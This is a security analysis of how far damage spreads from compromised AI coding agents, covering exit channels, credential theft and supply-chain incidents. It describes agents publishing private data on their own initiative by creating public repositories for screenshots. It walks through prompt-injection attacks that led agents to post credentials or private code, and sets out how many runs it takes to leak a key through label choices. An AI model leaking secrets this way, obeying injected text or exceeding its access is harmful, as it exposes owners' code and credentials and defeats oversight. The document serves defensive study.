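An agent can leak private material through network requests other than deliberate uploads. Willison points out that a tool can pass information to an attacker by loading an image or offering a link for somebody to click. GitHub Agentic Workflows therefore runs the agent in a container whose internet traffic must go through a firewall. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) acknowledges that a compromised agent could also hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. A firewall leaves those channels open because the agent needs them for its work.

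Which outputs count as exit channels depends on the adversary, so the analyst should go through the channels once for each kind of adversary. The contractor can read comments in the private payment repository, so the agent could leak a key to the contractor by posting it in a comment there. An attacker whose text arrived through a customer's bug report cannot see that comment, and would need the agent to make a network request or post somewhere public.

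Operators can also leave a channel open by accident. If a GitHub Agentic Workflow lists no outputs, GitHub lets the agent create one issue per run by default. Each issue can hold 65,000 characters, and anyone can read it if the repository is public.

### Sending a key through labels

If an agent chooses freely among n options in each run, its choice can carry log₂ n bits. A secret of k bits then takes this many runs:

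runs = ⌈k ÷ log₂ n⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With eight labels, each choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so leaking a 128-bit key takes 128 ÷ 3 ≈ 42.7 runs, which rounds up to 43. An observer who knows which three bits each label stands for can reconstruct the key from the labels on 43 pull requests.

The rules for choosing matter as much as the number of labels:

| What the agent may choose in each run | Possible choices | Bits per run | Runs for a 128-bit key |
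|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 128 |
| One of four labels | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| One of eight labels | 8 | 3 | 43 |
| Up to three of eight labels, or none | 93 | about 6.5 | 20 |
| Any combination of eight labels | 256 | 8 | 16 |

Halving the list from eight labels to four adds only 21 runs to the number a compromised agent needs to leak the private material. Letting the agent combine labels from a list of the same length more than halves the number of runs. In 2025, *Safe Outputs*, an early version of the documentation from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, described a list of permitted labels and a default maximum of three. Such a list has to be enforced outside the model, because a compromised agent that can invent its own labels can write free text in their names.

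These figures apply if the adversary controls the agent in every run and the agent finds the same key each time. If the agent ignores some of the injected text or picks a wrong label, the adversary needs more runs.

### What rate limits and fixed choices achieve

Operators can limit how often each user may start an agent. An example in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* allows five runs per hour. An adversary with one account could start five runs at the beginning of each hour, so the 43 runs needed to extract the key would take a little over eight hours. Under the strictest setting, one run every three hours, they would take just over five days.

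The limit applies to each user separately, so several accounts working together could finish sooner. By default, it also exempts everyone with write access to the repository, so it may not slow down an adversary who has taken over a developer's account.

An eight-hour delay makes a great difference for some secrets and almost none for others. The job token changes with every run, so an adversary who extracted three bits per run would end up with fragments of 43 different tokens, all expired. The cloud key stays the same between runs, so the limit helps mainly by giving somebody more time to become suspicious of 43 oddly labelled pull requests.

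Replacing free text with fixed choices has a much larger effect. If each character is one of 64 possibilities, it carries 6 bits, so a 65,000-character issue carries 390,000 bits, enough for about 3,000 128-bit keys. A choice among eight labels carries 3 bits, a reduction by a factor of 130,000.

Short secrets can still get through quickly. A password from a list of 10,000 common ones needs 14 bits, which takes five runs with eight labels. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether a scanner checks the refund module, takes one run. Analysts should therefore compare a narrow channel's capacity with the smallest piece of information useful to an adversary, which may be much smaller than a key.

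Fixed choices also have to cover every output. The annotations on a check result and the label on a commit status can carry text unless a program outside the model fills them in. Timing may also reveal something, as in Lampson's example, since anyone can see whether a job in a public repository took two minutes or ten.

A code-review agent that can only choose between "looks fine" and "needs attention" cannot point out which line is wrong. So most operators will want free text, and they have to assume that anything the agent can read may appear in it.

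### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) showed that AI agents from three vendors could return credentials through GitHub itself. Guan found the pattern in an Anthropic product, then tested it with Johns Hopkins University researchers on products from Google and GitHub. In each case, an outsider supplied text on GitHub, the agent read it during its normal work, and the agent's ordinary output included credentials from the runner. The attacker did not need a server to receive them.

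| Agent | Text the outsider supplied | Where the credentials came out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title | A review comment and the job log |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | An issue with text that GitHub does not display | A file in a pull request |

The Claude agent presented the credentials as a security finding. A reader might have taken the comment for a normal part of the review until they noticed what it contained.

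The Copilot case is the most useful for studying exit channels because GitHub had added three protections outside the model. It removed sensitive variables from the environment of shell commands, scanned changes for secrets before the agent pushed them, and restricted network traffic to a list of permitted destinations. The agent could still reach credentials held by other programs on the runner. The scanner did not detect them in the form the agent wrote them. The firewall let them through because the agent has to push its work to GitHub, and a push containing credentials goes to the same destination as an ordinary one. The pull request included a 158-kilobyte file containing four credentials.

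An outsider's pull request could expose secrets only in repositories that make them available to runs from forks. The Copilot attack required someone with access to assign the issue to the agent, although that person would have seen only the harmless part of the issue. Guan demonstrated what private material could leave, but did not report thefts from real projects.

Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 on a ten-point scale, but said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the command Guan had used, expanded its security documentation and paid a bounty of $100. Guan objects that blocking one command leaves other ways to get the same data, and recommends instead listing the few tools the agent may use. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.

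GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that posed no significant risk. After Guan showed that the software was designed to keep these variables from the agent, GitHub reopened the case and paid $500. It called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Guan told Lyons that some users were still running a vulnerable version. The security team at a company running such a version could have been unaware of an open exit channel that the vendor knew about.

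### GitLost

The credentials in Guan's tests were on the runner. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes a leak of repository contents that the security company Noma found in a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows in a public repository. The workflow started when a person or an automatic rule assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

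Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automatic rule assigned it to the agent, which fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted the text of both in a reply that anyone could read. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the request also covered another public repository, which had no README.

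In terms of permissions, the flow was:

organization-wide read access → agent → public comment

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a separate job to post an agent's comments, but that job did not prevent the disclosure because the operator's list of permitted outputs included comments. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi calls the comment a built-in publishing mechanism.

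An operator had to enable the organization-wide access. GitHub says these agents can normally read only the current repository and public ones, and an operator has to supply another credential for other private repositories. The agent can then read everything that credential covers unless another setting narrows the list. An operator who added the credential so that the agent could look up code in a related project would also have made it possible for the agent to reveal that code in a public comment.

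GitHub had safeguards meant to stop the agent from doing this, but Noma's researchers got past them by rewording the request. Willison is sceptical of such safeguards in general, and argues that catching 95 percent of attacks would count as failure in web security. GitLost supports the narrower point that an attacker can keep rewording a request until it works.

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. Noma did not expect a code fix and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* appeared that month, and did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site.

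GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a rule that would block this flow. It attaches secrecy tags to data and to the places where an agent can write. If T(agent) is the set of tags the agent carries and T(destination) is the set on the place it wants to write to, the agent may write only if:

T(agent) ⊆ T(destination)

An agent that has read a private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the rule stops the agent from commenting there, though it can still comment inside the private repository. The rule depends on software that identifies each source of data and tags it correctly. A key in the runner's environment has no tag unless something assigns one, so the rule could miss the kind of leak that Guan found.

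### Thousands of screenshots and no attacker

Coding agents have also published private material while trying to complete their users' tasks. In September 2026, *PixelLeak*, by the security company Glow, reported more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. Developers at more than 300 organizations had exposed the images, and Glow found no attacker behind the leak.

The usual cause was that GitHub's tools did not let agents attach images to a pull request from the command line, although people can do so in a web browser. Developers asked agents to change a screen and show reviewers how it looked before and after. Some agents put the images in a public repository and linked to them from the pull request.

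Glow reproduced this in a lab with Claude Code and the model Opus 5. It asked the agent to change the colour of a heading in a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent had received no hostile text, but it noted in its reasoning that images stored in the private repository would not display for reviewers, and it created a new public repository for two screenshots.

At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the published images showed a utility company's billing records. The agent ran on a developer's laptop and used the developer's personal GitHub account, so the manufacturer's security team did not notice. In 93 percent of the cases Glow found, the images were in personal accounts. A company that checks only its own GitHub organization would miss them.

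The practice also spread from one agent to another. Within about a week, more than a dozen agents at a software vendor saved the workaround as a skill, a set of reusable instructions. Together they published more than 1,000 images and screen recordings, and some of these revealed features that the vendor had not yet released.

About a third of the affected organizations had developers who used gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. People can run it themselves, so agents may not have published every image in the count. Glow did not name the organizations, so the total is hard to check. The lab test confirms the mechanism, but one reproduction cannot show how often agents behave this way.

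The leak required only two parts of Willison's trifecta, private data and a way to communicate outward, so keeping hostile text away from the agent would not have prevented it. The relevant permission for a blast-radius estimate is the ability to create a public repository, which lets an agent open an exit channel that did not exist when the operator made the inventory. A compromised agent could use that channel deliberately. Scanners that look for secrets in text would probably miss a password in a screenshot.

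### Why deletion may come too late

An owner who finds a secret in a comment can delete the comment at once, which keeps later visitors from seeing the secret there. But the adversary may have been waiting for the comment and copied it within seconds, and GitHub may have emailed the text to everyone who follows the discussion.

The same output may exist in several places. In Guan's test of the Claude agent, the credentials appeared in both the job log and the review comment, so deleting the comment would have left them in the log. In the Copilot test, they were in a commit, so they would have stayed in the repository's history even if somebody had deleted the file.

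Glow advises owners to remove leaked images everywhere, ask anyone with a copy to delete it, and replace any credentials legible in the images. It also recommends checking former employees' accounts, gists (pages for sharing snippets) and release attachments, because a repository's releases can contain images even when its file list looks empty.

Replacing a credential makes every copy of the old one useless, so it should come before the search for copies. It does not undo anything the adversary did while the credential still worked. Source code, billing records and plans for unreleased features cannot be invalidated in this way. If an agent posts such material where an adversary could have seen it, it is safest to assume that the adversary has it permanently, even if the post was online for only a minute.

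## How far could the damage spread beyond one repository?

Damage can spread beyond one repository when an agent's credential covers several. The agent in the GitLost test could publish private code because its credential covered a whole organization. Damage can also spread through a vendor that holds credentials for many customers' code, or through a release pipeline, the series of CI/CD jobs that builds and publishes software for others to install.

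### One credential for many repositories

LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to language models, had an experimental platform whose coding agents opened pull requests. The platform did this with a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's organization. Nobody had narrowed the token's permissions, so it gave full control of every repository (Jensen and Wang, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, 2026).

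On 27 May 2026, somebody accidentally committed the LiteLLM platform's master key to a public repository. LiteLLM soon removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and take the owner's token. The attacker then ran jobs in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of those runs within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

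The attacker first tried to change the release process through an ordinary pull request but could not get the required approval, so they used the owner's token to switch off the approval rules. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. LiteLLM normally requires approval from an account tied to a device in its office, but it had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish more often. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

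The agents only needed to open pull requests, but the platform's token could rewrite the rules for every repository. At Todoist, a to-do-list app, a stolen credential let an attacker move from three repositories to the company's cloud systems and data from about three million accounts, as Faisal reports in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* (2026).

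### One key for many customers

Many review services are GitHub Apps. The vendor holds a private key for its app and uses it to request short-lived tokens for each customer's installation. GitHub says the private key does not expire and has to be revoked manually.

Let P be the app's permissions and Rᵢ the set of repositories that customer i has opened to it. Whoever holds the private key has the permissions P on every repository in:

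R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

Each customer controls only which of its own repositories the app can access. The payment company can limit its own exposure by giving the app access to one repository instead of all of them, but it cannot reduce the key's value to a thief.

GitGuardian found 4,802 of these private keys in public code next to an app's identification number, and 474 of them still worked, as Mascellino reports in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (2026). The working keys belonged to 440 apps, of which 72 percent could read private code and 207 could change it. Most of the apps had a single installation, so their keys opened one customer's repositories. But about 300 organizations had installed one of the apps, a tool for issuing access tokens. Its key had been public since January 2024, and anyone holding it could change code and administer organizations.

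### CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is a hosted code-review service. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (2025), Amiet, a researcher at Kudelski Security, describes obtaining the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App in January 2025. CodeRabbit checked pull requests with a language model and dozens of conventional code-checking tools. One of these tools, RuboCop, ran outside the sandbox that isolated the others. Amiet opened a pull request that made RuboCop execute code on CodeRabbit's production server, where the environment variables included the app's key, a database password and keys for several language models.

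The language model reviewed Amiet's pull request and warned of a critical security risk, but the server ran the code anyway, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would have made no difference.

Amiet used the key to look at a couple of installations and to list CodeRabbit's own private repositories. An attacker could have copied or changed customers' private code, replaced the files in their releases with malware, or accessed the database. Amiet did none of this, partly to avoid disrupting the service.

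The often-quoted figure of one million repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet notes that it probably includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key would not have opened. The GitHub App had more than 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository, so the key could have opened somewhere between 80,000 and one million repositories.

According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour of hearing from Amiet, replaced the exposed secrets within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It also audited its other services and found none outside the sandbox, and it reported no evidence that anyone else had gained access.

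The app had write access to code, which is not needed to read a change and comment on it. Without that permission, a thief could not have altered customers' code, but could still have read private repositories, posted false reviews and forged commit statuses. The app lacked the "Workflows" permission, so a thief could not have edited workflow files directly.

### Qodo

Qodo's hosted review service, Qodo Merge Pro, had more than 15,000 installations. In April 2025, Amiet got it to print its environment variables in a comment (Amiet, *How We Exploited Qodo*, 2026). The variables included an administrator key for a company account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Qodo fixed the flaw the next day but did not replace the key. In September, Amiet found another flaw, ran code on the service's production server and obtained the same key, which still had administrator rights.

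Amiet confirmed the AWS key's permissions and listed the names of servers and stored secrets. With those permissions, an attacker could also have read the secrets, deleted servers or run up a large bill. Amiet and Qodo disagree about whether the key gave access to customers' repositories, and an outsider cannot settle the question. Qodo said the key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. Amiet pointed out that some of the names contained "prod", the usual abbreviation for production, and Qodo replied that somebody had misnamed them. But Amiet argues that an attacker running code on the production server could have reached customers' repositories without the key.

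Qodo fixed the second flaw and replaced the key. The company says in *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* that it hired an outside security firm and had found no sign of exploitation "at this stage". It gives customers little detail about which credentials Amiet reached.

Qodo's app could also write to customers' code, which again was more access than reviewing required. The settings that Amiet printed include an option to commit changelog updates, which was turned off, so at least part of the write access served a feature that not every customer used.

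Administrator keys are commonly leaked. In a new check of 10,616 leaked AWS keys, Truffle Security found that 88 percent still worked, and that 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 2026). Truffle Security published the figures to launch a product for analyzing such keys.

### Clinejection

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorized version of the coding agent Cline. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains it with this chain:

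issue → triage agent → shared cache → nightly release job → publishing token → unauthorized release

In December 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Its token could read the code and edit issues but could not push code, so a list of its permissions would have looked fairly safe.

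The triage agent's workflow shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An adversary who controlled the agent could put altered files into the cache. The release job would then load them and run the adversary's code with access to the publishing tokens. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that those tokens could also publish ordinary releases. Two of the registries Cline used tie tokens to a publisher instead of a product, and on npm Cline published both kinds of release as one package.

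Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several times to reach Cline. The company did not respond until Khan published the findings on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, even though the exposed one still worked. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0.

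Cline CLI 2.3.0 was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI assistant. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites a count by the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads by then.

The unauthorized release certainly happened, but the account of how it happened is partly inference. Khan tested the first step of the attack in a copy of the repository and did not attack Cline's release job. Between 31 January and 3 February, that job failed in a way that suggested somebody had tampered with the cache. Khan thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker had used it.

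If the chain is right, the shared cache was the best link to remove. Cline's ordinary release job did not load files from it, and if the nightly job had not either, the triage agent could have been fully compromised without reaching the publishing tokens. Letting only maintainers start the agent, or taking away its shell, would also have broken the chain, but any other compromised job that could write to the cache would still have had the same path to the tokens. Deleting the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release on 17 February, though not an earlier one.

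### From a package to its users

A malicious release spreads the damage to people who have never used the compromised agent. Their machines may hold their own secrets, so an analyst has to calculate effective reach again for each machine.

The added program was harmless to Cline's users, but the same adversary could have published malware. The exposed tokens also covered Cline's extension for code editors, and Khan cites a company announcement of five million installations. Cline replaced those tokens in time and found no unauthorized versions of the extension when it audited its releases.

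The LiteLLM version that the attacker published in October contained malware that collected credentials. It was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). The attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because a CI/CD system may fetch the same package many times.

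An earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March 2026, shows that damage can pass through several projects in a row. Attackers took over Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline, and used it to publish two malicious LiteLLM releases. SOCRadar, a security company, estimates the possible exposure at more than 2,500 organizations and about 434,000 CI/CD files. Ofonagoro writes in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) that the releases "may have exposed" these organizations' credentials.

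### What a customer can find out about a vendor

The payment company can see its own side of an arrangement with a review service, because GitHub shows it the permissions of the service's app and the repositories the app can open. The company can also check whether the app uses its permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *Excessive GitHub App permissions* describes a rule that flags an app with write access to an organization if it has not used that access for more than 30 days. Palo Alto Networks suggests removing the app if nobody uses it, and otherwise asking its maker to reduce the permissions.

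Customers can see little of how a vendor runs its app and handles its keys. A CodeRabbit customer in 2024 could have learned that the app could write to their code, but not that RuboCop ran on the same server as the app's private key. CodeRabbit calls that setup an oversight. A GitHub app can have up to 25 private keys, and a customer does not know how many there are or who has them. GitHub (2024) introduced the limit partly to discourage developers from sharing keys among several parties.

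A customer's own logs may not show a theft either. Mascellino notes that a thief with the private key gets tokens that look exactly like the vendor's. When CodeRabbit's case became public, people replying to curuinor on the forum Hacker News asked whether the company had checked every use of its key with GitHub, and how it could tell which uses were genuine. In its statement, CodeRabbit says its investigation found no malicious activity, but does not explain how it checked.

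The company could put these questions to a vendor before installing its app:

- Does the environment that handles a contributor's code hold any secret besides a token for that repository?
- Where is the app's private key, and which programs can read it?
- After replacing a key, how does the vendor confirm that the old one no longer works?
- Can the vendor match each use of the key to a review that a customer requested?
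- How soon would it tell customers about an exposed key if it found no evidence of theft?

The third question matters because Qodo, Cline and LiteLLM each left a key working after learning it had been exposed. Cline now tests the old credential itself instead of relying on a management page. The last question matters because CodeRabbit published its account in August 2025, nearly seven months after the fix and on the same day as Amiet's.

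Gill, Khanna and Loker (2025) write in CodeRabbit's *Our security posture* that each review runs in a sandbox whose only secret is a short-lived token for the repository under review. They add that the sandbox cannot reach the company's internal network and that a separate service handles the tokens. Customers have to take this description largely on trust, although they can ask for the results of the outside security tests it mentions.

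Outsiders can check how a vendor has responded to security researchers more easily than they can inspect its servers. Cline left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks while its website advertised SOC 2, a common standard for auditing how companies protect data. Qodo acknowledged "misalignments in response timelines" and set up a dedicated security contact after an earlier report from Amiet about its open-source tool.

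A company could run its own review agent instead of relying on a vendor's key. A breach of that agent would not expose thousands of other customers, but the company would have to protect its own credentials. LiteLLM, which ran its own agent platform, left the leaked master key working for more than four months. CodeRabbit, which had far more to lose, replaced its secrets within three hours of the report.

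### Would short-lived, single-repository tokens have contained the damage?

An agent with a token that opens one repository and soon expires gives a thief little to take elsewhere. Such tokens would have helped in some of these cases, but only if no stronger credential was within reach:

| Case | Would such tokens have contained it? |
|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Yes, if the server had held no other secrets |
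| Qodo | Only partly, because the AWS key was a separate credential |
| Cline | No, because the triage agent already had one |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Mostly, because the attacker would not have gained an owner's powers |

In the CodeRabbit test, Amiet's pull request was in Amiet's own repository, so a token limited to that repository would have given Amiet no new access. CodeRabbit's tokens were already short-lived, but this did not help because the server also held the private key that creates them. The separation that Gill and colleagues describe moves this key away from the contributor's code. Some part of the service must still hold the key, and a breach of that part would again affect every customer.

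Qodo would have needed to apply the same principle to its cloud account by using a key that allowed only what the review service did. At LiteLLM, someone who had broken into the platform could have kept collecting new tokens as the platform issued them. They could have used those tokens to make unwanted changes to the agents' repositories, but not to turn off the approval rules that had already stopped the attacker once.

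Cline's triage agent had only the normal job token. The damage spread from one job to another within a single repository, through a cache that the token's permissions didn't cover. A short-lived credential would have helped later in the attack, because the npm token still worked eight days after Cline thought it had revoked it. Cline now publishes to npm without a long-lived token, and each release carries a signed record of the workflow run and source commit it came from. An attacker can no longer steal an npm token and use it a week later, but code that gets into the release job could still publish while the job is running.

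## How can the possible damage be estimated in numbers?

A company can estimate the damage in money by listing what an adversary could reach through the agent, estimating the loss for each item, and multiplying the total by the chance of a compromise. It can then use the result to compare two setups or weigh a restriction against its cost.

### An invented company

In this invented example, a company has 12 repositories, 10 of them private. A code-review agent works on one of the two public repositories, where its approvals count towards merging. The agent's token can read all 12 because someone chose the organization-wide option during installation.

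The history of the private repositories contains six secrets, four of which no longer work. One of the two that still work is a password for the customer database, which accepts connections from the internet. The other gives access to a server that nobody has examined yet, so the table has no row for it.

| Resource | Route | Exit channel | Loss | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Token, private history, live password | Public comment containing the password | $500,000 | The password is easy to replace, but nobody can recall copied records |
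| Private code | Token | Public comments | $200,000 | Nobody can recall the copies |
| False approvals | The agent's right to approve changes | The review itself | $100,000 | Easy before a release, harder afterwards |
| Reconnaissance | Restricted security alerts for the public repository | A comment or a choice of labels | $10,000 | Fixing the flaws makes the information useless |
| Total | | | $810,000 | |

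If p is the yearly chance of a compromise and L is the total loss that follows, the expected yearly loss is p × L. Limiting the token to the repository under review removes the first two lines of the table, which leaves $110,000:

| What the token can read | Loss after a compromise | Expected yearly loss at 5% | Expected yearly loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 repositories | $810,000 | $40,500 | $162,000 |
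| Only the repository under review | $110,000 | $5,500 | $22,000 |

The expected loss of $40,500 a year is an average. With a 5 percent annual chance of compromise, the company would lose nothing in about 19 years out of 20 and $810,000 in the other, which a small company might not survive. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI deployment, therefore treats expected loss as a lower bound on the cost to a risk-averse organization.

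The calculation also assumes that an adversary who takes over the agent causes all four losses in full. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, separates the chance of a failure from the chance that the failure leads to harm. If only half of adversaries would find the database password, the expected loss from it at a 5 percent chance of compromise would be $12,500 a year instead of $25,000. Blast-radius analysis normally keeps the higher figure because it estimates what an adversary could do.

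### When the chance of compromise cancels out

The ratio between the two setups is the same at 5 percent and at 20 percent:

(p × 810,000) ÷ (p × 110,000) ≈ 7.4

Organization-wide read access makes the expected loss about seven times as large, whatever the value of p. But the value of restricting access does depend on p. The restriction reduces the expected loss by p × $700,000 a year, which is $35,000 if p is 5 percent and $7,000 if p is 1 percent. A narrower token that caused $10,000 of extra work a year would pay for itself only if p were above about 1.4 percent.

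The ratio stays at 7.4 only if both setups are equally likely to be compromised. Srivastava points out that the chance of an attack depends on the system and its controls. If the narrower token made the agent a less attractive target and p fell from 5 to 3 percent, the expected loss would fall to $3,300 and the ratio would rise to about 12. But staff might feel safe enough to let any stranger start the agent. If that raised p to 20 percent, the expected loss would be $22,000, and the restriction would cut the original figure by only about half.

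A change in who attacks can also alter the ratio. Suppose p rises from 5 to 20 percent because of new attackers who only want false approvals and information about the public repository. They would cause losses of $110,000 under either setup. The expected loss with the wide token would then be:

0.05 × 810,000 + 0.15 × 110,000 = 57,000

With the narrow token it would be $22,000, so the ratio would be 2.6.

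Losses that happen without an adversary do not cancel out of the ratio either. If the agent's own mistakes cost the company $5,000 a year under both setups, the ratio would be 4.3 at a 5 percent chance of compromise and 6.2 at 20 percent.

### Where could the 5 percent come from?

A real company would have little data for choosing p. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calculates expected loss similarly, as severity × probability × usage. It notes that incident data are scarce, though growing quickly, and that insurers' loss tables will soon be out of date because the technology changes fast.

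The company could attack its own agent and count the successes. If none of 299 independent trials succeeded, it could say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate was below 1 percent, according to Srivastava's calculations. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 percent would take 2,995 trials without a success. These limits hold only if real attacks resemble the ones in the test, and an adversary who has studied the defences may try something else.

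To turn a success rate per attempt into a yearly chance, the company also has to guess the number of attempts. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a formula for repeated steps that works for repeated attacks too. If each of T independent attempts succeeds with probability h, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 1 percent, five attempts a year give a 4.9 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give about 20 percent. The company's two values for p could therefore describe the same agent facing different numbers of attempts.

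Guards make the estimate harder because their miss rates can be multiplied only if they fail independently. If one guard misses 10 percent of attacks and another misses 20 percent, 2 percent would get past both under independence. Without that assumption, a standard bound that Srivastava applies gives a range from none to 10 percent. Two filters that use the same language model may well fail on the same attacks.

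Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, show how multiplying averages can also understate the loss. They estimate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its blast radius (the amount of data, money or systems exposed). An attack can raise all three together, because it makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the people who could repair the damage, and gives the agent wider access. In their simulation of 500,000 customer-service sessions, multiplying the separate averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, while the actual average was $1,775. These figures are illustrative too, but the reason for the gap, that the three factors rise together, does not depend on them.

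The invented company avoids part of this error because its loss estimates already assume a compromise, but it still has to set them with an adversary in mind. A database theft by somebody who deletes the logs will probably cost more than an accidental exposure that staff notice within an hour.

### The BR0 to BR4 levels

Severity scales avoid money values by giving each outcome a level or a score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, use a five-level scale for data agents, which answer questions by querying databases and running code. They ran 150 attacks designed to cause unauthorized actions or outputs on each of four open-source agents, and recorded how far the effects spread:

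| Level | Furthest effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR0 | None | 76.0% | 59.3% | 63.3–76.7% |
| BR1 | The current response | 6.7% | 10.7% | 3.3–12.7% |
| BR2 | Later turns in the same session | 8.0% | 18.7% | 17.3–19.3% |
| BR3 | The agent's container or sandbox | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| BR4 | The host machine, the network, or files outside the permitted workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% | 2.7–4.7% |

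DB-GPT runs generated code in a container, and none of the attacks escaped it. DataInterpreter resisted more attacks overall, mainly because it often failed to connect to the database, but it also had the largest share of attacks at BR4.

The levels rank outcomes by how far an attack spreads, but the steps between them are not equal, so averaging them can mislead. DB-GPT's average level is 0.82 and DataInterpreter's is 0.60, which makes DB-GPT look worse even though it was the only one of the four agents where no attack reached the host. For a blast-radius estimate, the highest level reached is more useful than the average. The percentages also depend on how often the agent resists an attack, which is not part of a blast radius.

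The scale cannot rank outcomes by value. Revealing the whole customer database in a single response could count as BR1, while writing a harmless file outside the workspace would count as BR4. Assigning a level also requires a record of what the agent did, so Wang, Wang and colleagues could not measure the levels for Databricks and BigQuery, two commercial services that did not expose their execution traces.

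### Scores for actions and flaws

Shi and colleagues rate individual actions. An action's risk is the highest of three ratings:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Scope, also called the blast radius, is low for an action confined to one user's session and high for one that could affect critical infrastructure or many customers. Reading the database password would get a high score for confidentiality even though it changes nothing. The score leaves out likelihood, so a guard can use it to judge how much harm an action could do before allowing it.

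This score can rank a dangerous action above a harmless one, but it is the same for an action that is bad in one respect and one that is equally bad in all three. It also does not add up the damage from a series of actions. Shi and colleagues cite several existing ways to measure scope but do not choose one, so two companies' scores may not be comparable.

Ranking by the highest rating can also give a different order from ranking by an average. *Bounded Agents* uses a weighted average, which ranks a production database above a customer record. The customer record would come first if ranked by highest single rating, because its sensitivity is rated 1.0 and the database's highest rating is 0.9.

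OWASP, a foundation for software security, has a scale for flaws in agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March, as announced by Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from CVSS, a widely used severity score for software flaws that runs from 0 to 10, and adds to it:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for agent qualities such as autonomy and memory. T reflects whether attackers are known to use the flaw, and M lowers the score if the operator has protections in place. For example, in an agent with F = 4, T = 0.97 and M = 1, a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 scores 7.6, so the agent's abilities raise it from medium to high severity.

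AIVSS can help a company decide which flaw to fix first. But a read-only agent gets zero for its tools, whether it can read one repository or 12. That difference could only show up in the CVSS part of the score, which includes effects on other systems.

OWASP warns against averaging the scores and recommends treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. Scores from different versions are not comparable. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the two parts of the score instead of adding to the CVSS score. A threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 therefore scored 6.3. In version 0.8, the same threat would score at least 8.9 before the reduction for protections.

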